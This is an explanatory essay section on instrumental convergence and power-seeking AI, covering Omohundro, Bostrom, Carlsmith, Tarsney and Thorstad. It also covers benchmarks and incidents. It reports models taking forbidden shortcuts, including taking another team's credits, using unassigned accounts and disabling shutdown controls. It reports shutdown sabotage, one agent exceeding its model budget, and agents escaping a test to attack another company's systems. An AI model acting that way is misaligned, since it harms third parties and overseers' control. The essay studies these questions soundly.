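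Shulman therefore suggested that, if nobody can make AIs robustly safe, people could reduce the danger by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts prices on such a bargain. An AI that values every unit of resources equally, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half the universe in return for not trying. The paper proposes training AIs to have sharply diminishing returns instead. One example is the utility function $u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$, where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose this AI also has a 50% chance of taking over, gets nothing if it fails, and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay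 what they promise. An offer of $x$ dollars is enough if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.50$$

which gives about $394. An AI can be too risk-averse, however. This one would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, but an AI ten times as risk-averse would steal the $10.

The bargain fails if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. *Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that extremely powerful systems may think so. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises a further objection to letting a young AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for a share of the future. The AI probably would not value keeping promises for their own sake, so it would have no reason to honour the deal once it no longer needed human consent.

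Regular payments avoid part of this problem, because they do not depend on the AI keeping a promise once it is too strong to punish. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* notes that developers can stop paying if they catch the AI doing something dangerous. Such payments can work only while developers can still withhold them. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore proposes using that period to pay AIs to reveal any unintended goals and to help make their more powerful successors safe.

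## How the paper was cited, disputed and tested

In the 2010 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited Omohundro's chess robot. They wrote that Omohundro "hypothesizes that even an innocuous chess program could pose a risk to society" (reproduced in the post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*). They paired the robot with an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, which they had already used in their 2003 edition. Minsky imagined a program that sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and takes over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Russell and Norvig concluded that any program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its owner only wants it to play chess or prove theorems.

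AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 without taking over the Earth. That goal therefore did not require a planet's resources, so the case does not show what a system would do if its goal required them and it could take them.

### From drives to instrumental convergence

In 2012, Bostrom called Omohundro's papers "pioneering" and wrote that his own paper had the same underlying idea. He objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower can sometimes resist. As an example, he noted that we wouldn't normally say people have a "drive" to fill out tax forms, even though doing so helps them achieve other goals.

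Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is weaker than Omohundro's claim that the drives will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom also argued that the usefulness of resources depends on an agent's situation as well as its goal, which is why he could exempt agents with strong competitors.

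Bostrom reached the same conclusion in fewer steps. Omohundro first argued that self-improvement turns a system into a rational economic agent, whereas Bostrom assumed only that the agent is skilled at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve its goals. He added that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. His thesis therefore avoids most of Bales's objections to the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

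Bostrom paired the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Omohundro's chess robot example depends on a similar assumption. If a very intelligent robot would inevitably come to care about more than chess, nobody could predict its behaviour from a utility function that counts only chess wins.

Omohundro and Bostrom also differ over how firmly a system will hold on to its goals. Omohundro described the situations in which a system would want to change its utility function as rare and artificial. Bostrom listed some that seem fairly ordinary. For example, an agent that nobody trusts might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they will make deals with it. It would then have a reason not to steal from its partners even when it could get away with it.

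Omohundro restated his argument in a 2014 journal article, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*. In the preprint, he wrote that systems will become more rational as they acquire more resources. On this account, rationality leads a system to seek resources, which in turn make it more rational. The publisher's press release, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), opened with a warning that a chess computer might be "a very sore loser". It also quoted Omohundro's claim that "Most simple utility functions will cause harmful behaviour", and reported his proposal to develop a series of provably safe systems before applying the technology more widely.

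### Carlsmith's argument about power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He wrote about power, a broader category than resources, and considered it useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Carlsmith's argument as six claims about what will happen by 2070:

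1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents that are aligned, meaning that they pursue what people want, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
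6. This will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Convergence supports Carlsmith's third and fourth claims. If power helps with most goals, most useful goals will give an agent a reason to seek it. Carlsmith doesn't need Omohundro's theory of self-improvement, but he does need to show that people will try, and fail, to counteract the tendency to seek power. Omohundro's definition of a drive leaves open whether they will.

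### Can a chess program want anything outside chess?

In 2018 the Dutch philosopher and computer scientist Jan Broersen disputed the chess example in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post on the blog of the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems. He argued that every AI so far runs an algorithm through a search space, the set of possibilities its designers have given it to consider. A chess program searches chess positions. Its goal has meaning only within that space, so more computing power will make it better at chess but never lead it to steal a computer. He thought hand-written rules, neural networks and evolved programs were all limited in this way.

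Broersen considered the reply that someone might build a chess player with a wider search space. He agreed that such a system could find the tactics Omohundro described, but thought the reply assumed what Omohundro had to prove. He wrote that people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

This concession leaves little disagreement about the robot, because Omohundro restricted his claim to systems that can model how their actions affect the world. The remaining dispute is about which systems people will build. Broersen doubted that a completely general search space could be manageable. But a language-model agent with terminal access doesn't need a general theory of possible actions. It can write any command the terminal accepts, including commands its designers never thought of, and some of these obtain money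 or computing power. Broersen's argument still applies to an ordinary chess engine, but it doesn't show that a language-model agent will stay within the methods its designers had in mind.

### How much convergence can be proved?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to state the convergence claim without assuming a specific kind of world, as earlier models had. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, for example, assumed a world divided into separate regions. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree of choices, chance events and final outcomes. The agent's strategy determines the probability of each outcome. In the simplest sense, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about every set of outcome probabilities available in the other, and more.

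Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by giving it a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance. Suppose the agent can take a path that leads to outcome A, or a path that lets it choose between A and B. If it prefers B, it takes the second path. If it prefers A, either path will do, and Tarsney assumes it picks one at random. It is equally likely to prefer either outcome, so it takes the path with more options 75% of the time. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random utility function is always more likely than not to choose greater power in this sense.

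A stronger result holds when extra power helps with every possible goal. Suppose that, with few resources, an agent can pick any of three outcomes and get it with a probability of 60%, with 20% for each of the others. More resources raise the chance of success to 80%, with 10% for each of the others. If A is its favourite outcome, the extra resources increase its expected utility by

$$0.2\,U(A) - 0.1\,U(B) - 0.1\,U(C)$$

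This is positive unless the agent values all three outcomes equally. Every agent with a preference will therefore choose more resources and accept some risk to get them. An agent that values A at 1 and the others at 0 will accept up to a 25% risk of ending up with nothing.

Tarsney's theorem is close to Omohundro's claim that resources help with almost any goal, but Tarsney warns that applying it to money, energy or computing power requires quite a bit of idealisation. Extra processors help a robot win at chess, for example, but are much less useful to an agent that wants a forest left undisturbed. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had also objected that if power just means the ability to pursue one's goals without any drawbacks, then it is useful by definition, which is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that such results still show when an agent would accept a disadvantage to gain power, though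 he concedes that real choices almost always involve giving up some options to get others.

He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them and has an equal chance of the other three. In the other situation, it can give one outcome a probability of 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. The better situation depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

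| Agent's preferences | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome, so which situation gives more useful power depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. It predicts much less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet life.

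Tarsney's results do not support Omohundro's account of self-improvement, because Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility. He is sceptical of the argument that competition or training will make them do so. His results also do not show that an agent will take power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each friend has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

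### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about convergence often combine. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the third claim, and Thorstad argues that neither the leading informal argument nor the leading theorem establishes it.

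Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that convergence scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas an intelligent agent needs several values to stay adaptable. Having several goals does not make money less useful, since money may help with all of them, but it does make a difference if one of those goals counts against stealing.

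Omohundro could accept the bank example, because values like Thorstad's can counteract a drive. The dispute is about whether AI systems will have such values. Omohundro expected trouble from the simple utility functions designers might write down. Thorstad replies that a language model doesn't receive its goals in this form and already understands a great deal about human morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

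This is good evidence that a model can recognise an absurd interpretation of a goal, but much weaker evidence about how an agent behaves over a long task when nobody points out the harmful option and asks for an opinion on it.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They showed that if one action leads to more future options than another, most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards among the possible states will favour the action with more options. Their model represents shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most arrangements favour staying on. Thorstad imagines replacing that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will choose to go there. Either people have an easy way to make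 AI harmless, or counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second conclusion.

He also questions whether the count of rearranged rewards is relevant to real agents. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming one, because his upbringing did not assign those values at random. Training does not assign goals to AI systems at random either.

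This weakens any reading of Omohundro's "almost any goal" as an estimate of how likely a real AI is to behave badly. It does not affect his reasoning about a particular goal, such as winning chess games. If training produces that goal and nothing that counts against theft, the number of other possible goals doesn't matter.

### Tests on language-model agents

Evidence from real systems is hard to interpret because an AI can acquire resources for several reasons. The resources may be useful for its goal, which is Omohundro's explanation. But a prompt may have encouraged the behavior, the AI may be playing a role familiar from its training text, or training may have rewarded similar actions. In earlier shutdown experiments, for example, models often sabotaged attempts to turn them off, but a follow-up analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

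In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed a benchmark to separate some of these explanations. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could cut usage and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it had to submit a job to a computing cluster before a deadline, and could get higher priority by using an account that wasn't assigned to it. Shortcuts in the other tasks included disabling shutdown controls and overriding maintenance.

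The researchers ran each task under eight conditions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rate varied with the condition, as these six show:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, task described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules vague | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
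| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The comparison between the two permitted conditions bears most directly on Omohundro's explanation. Models almost stopped using the shortcut when it was made useless, a change that should have had little effect if they were acting out of habit or playing a villain. Dramatic language made little difference. Blocking the official route, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate from 4 runs in 210 to 37.

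The transcripts are consistent with this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that 83 of the 86 cases involved a shortcut that served the task. In 74 of those, the model had first tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened a document with the relevant rules. In the budget task, when the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 cut usage as far as it safely could, then took 500 credits from another team to cover the rest. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

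But GLM-5.1 took only enough to close the gap. Omohundro predicted that systems would gather resources for general use, and there was little reason to do that in these short tasks. Three tasks, including the budget task, produced 73 of the 86 cases, and four others, including the computing task, produced the remaining 13. The behaviour also depended heavily on the model. Two Gemini models produced 57 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. All ten models could presumably infer that the credits would help, so differences in training or values must explain much of the variation.

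Small changes to the instructions also had a large effect. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most cases, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem. Both changes are simple examples of explicitly counteracting a tendency.

The experiment cannot show whether the models worked out that a shortcut would serve their goal or had learned in training to try whatever gets a task finished. Either would produce more shortcuts when the official route fails. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

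Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, examined training directly by testing OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers have released versions from many stages of its training. Later stages used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects and rewards correct ones. One might expect this training to strengthen instrumental behaviour steadily, because it optimises the model for success.

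The researchers used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). Another AI model judged whether each answer contained reasoning associated with instrumental goals. The rate rose from 25.0% to 38.2% after preference training, peaked at 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning that followed, then fell to 11.8% in the final model. A larger version also ended below its starting rate, at 22.4% compared with 35.5%.

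These results are evidence against a simple rule that more optimisation produces more instrumental reasoning, but they provide little evidence about resource acquisition. None of the benchmark's six categories covers it, although one covers hacking and another covers self-copying. The test also measures only what a model writes, not its actions. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues therefore put more weight on the direction of the change than on the exact rates.

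*RSIGym* (2026), which introduces an environment for testing whether AI agents can improve other AI systems, reports an actual incident in which Claude Opus 5 used models outside its set budget. It made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, before a monitoring system reported it and the researchers stopped the run. The sum was trivial, but the agent used a resource that its task did not permit. Because this is a single case with no comparison run, it is impossible to tell whether the agent wanted the extra computing power for its task or was only testing what it could reach.

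Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, described an investigation by the research nonprofit METR into a much larger incident, in which OpenAI agents cooperated during a test, escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company's systems. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate, said in an interview that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it was a generic capability that might help the group. This is closer to Omohundro's prediction than taking 500 credits to cover a known shortfall, because the agents sought something useful for many purposes before they had a particular use for it. But they were trying to pass tests that had no legitimate solution, much like the blocked tasks in *Instrumental Choices*. The incident therefore shows that capable agents can seek general-purpose resources without being told to, but not how often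 they would when an honest route is open.
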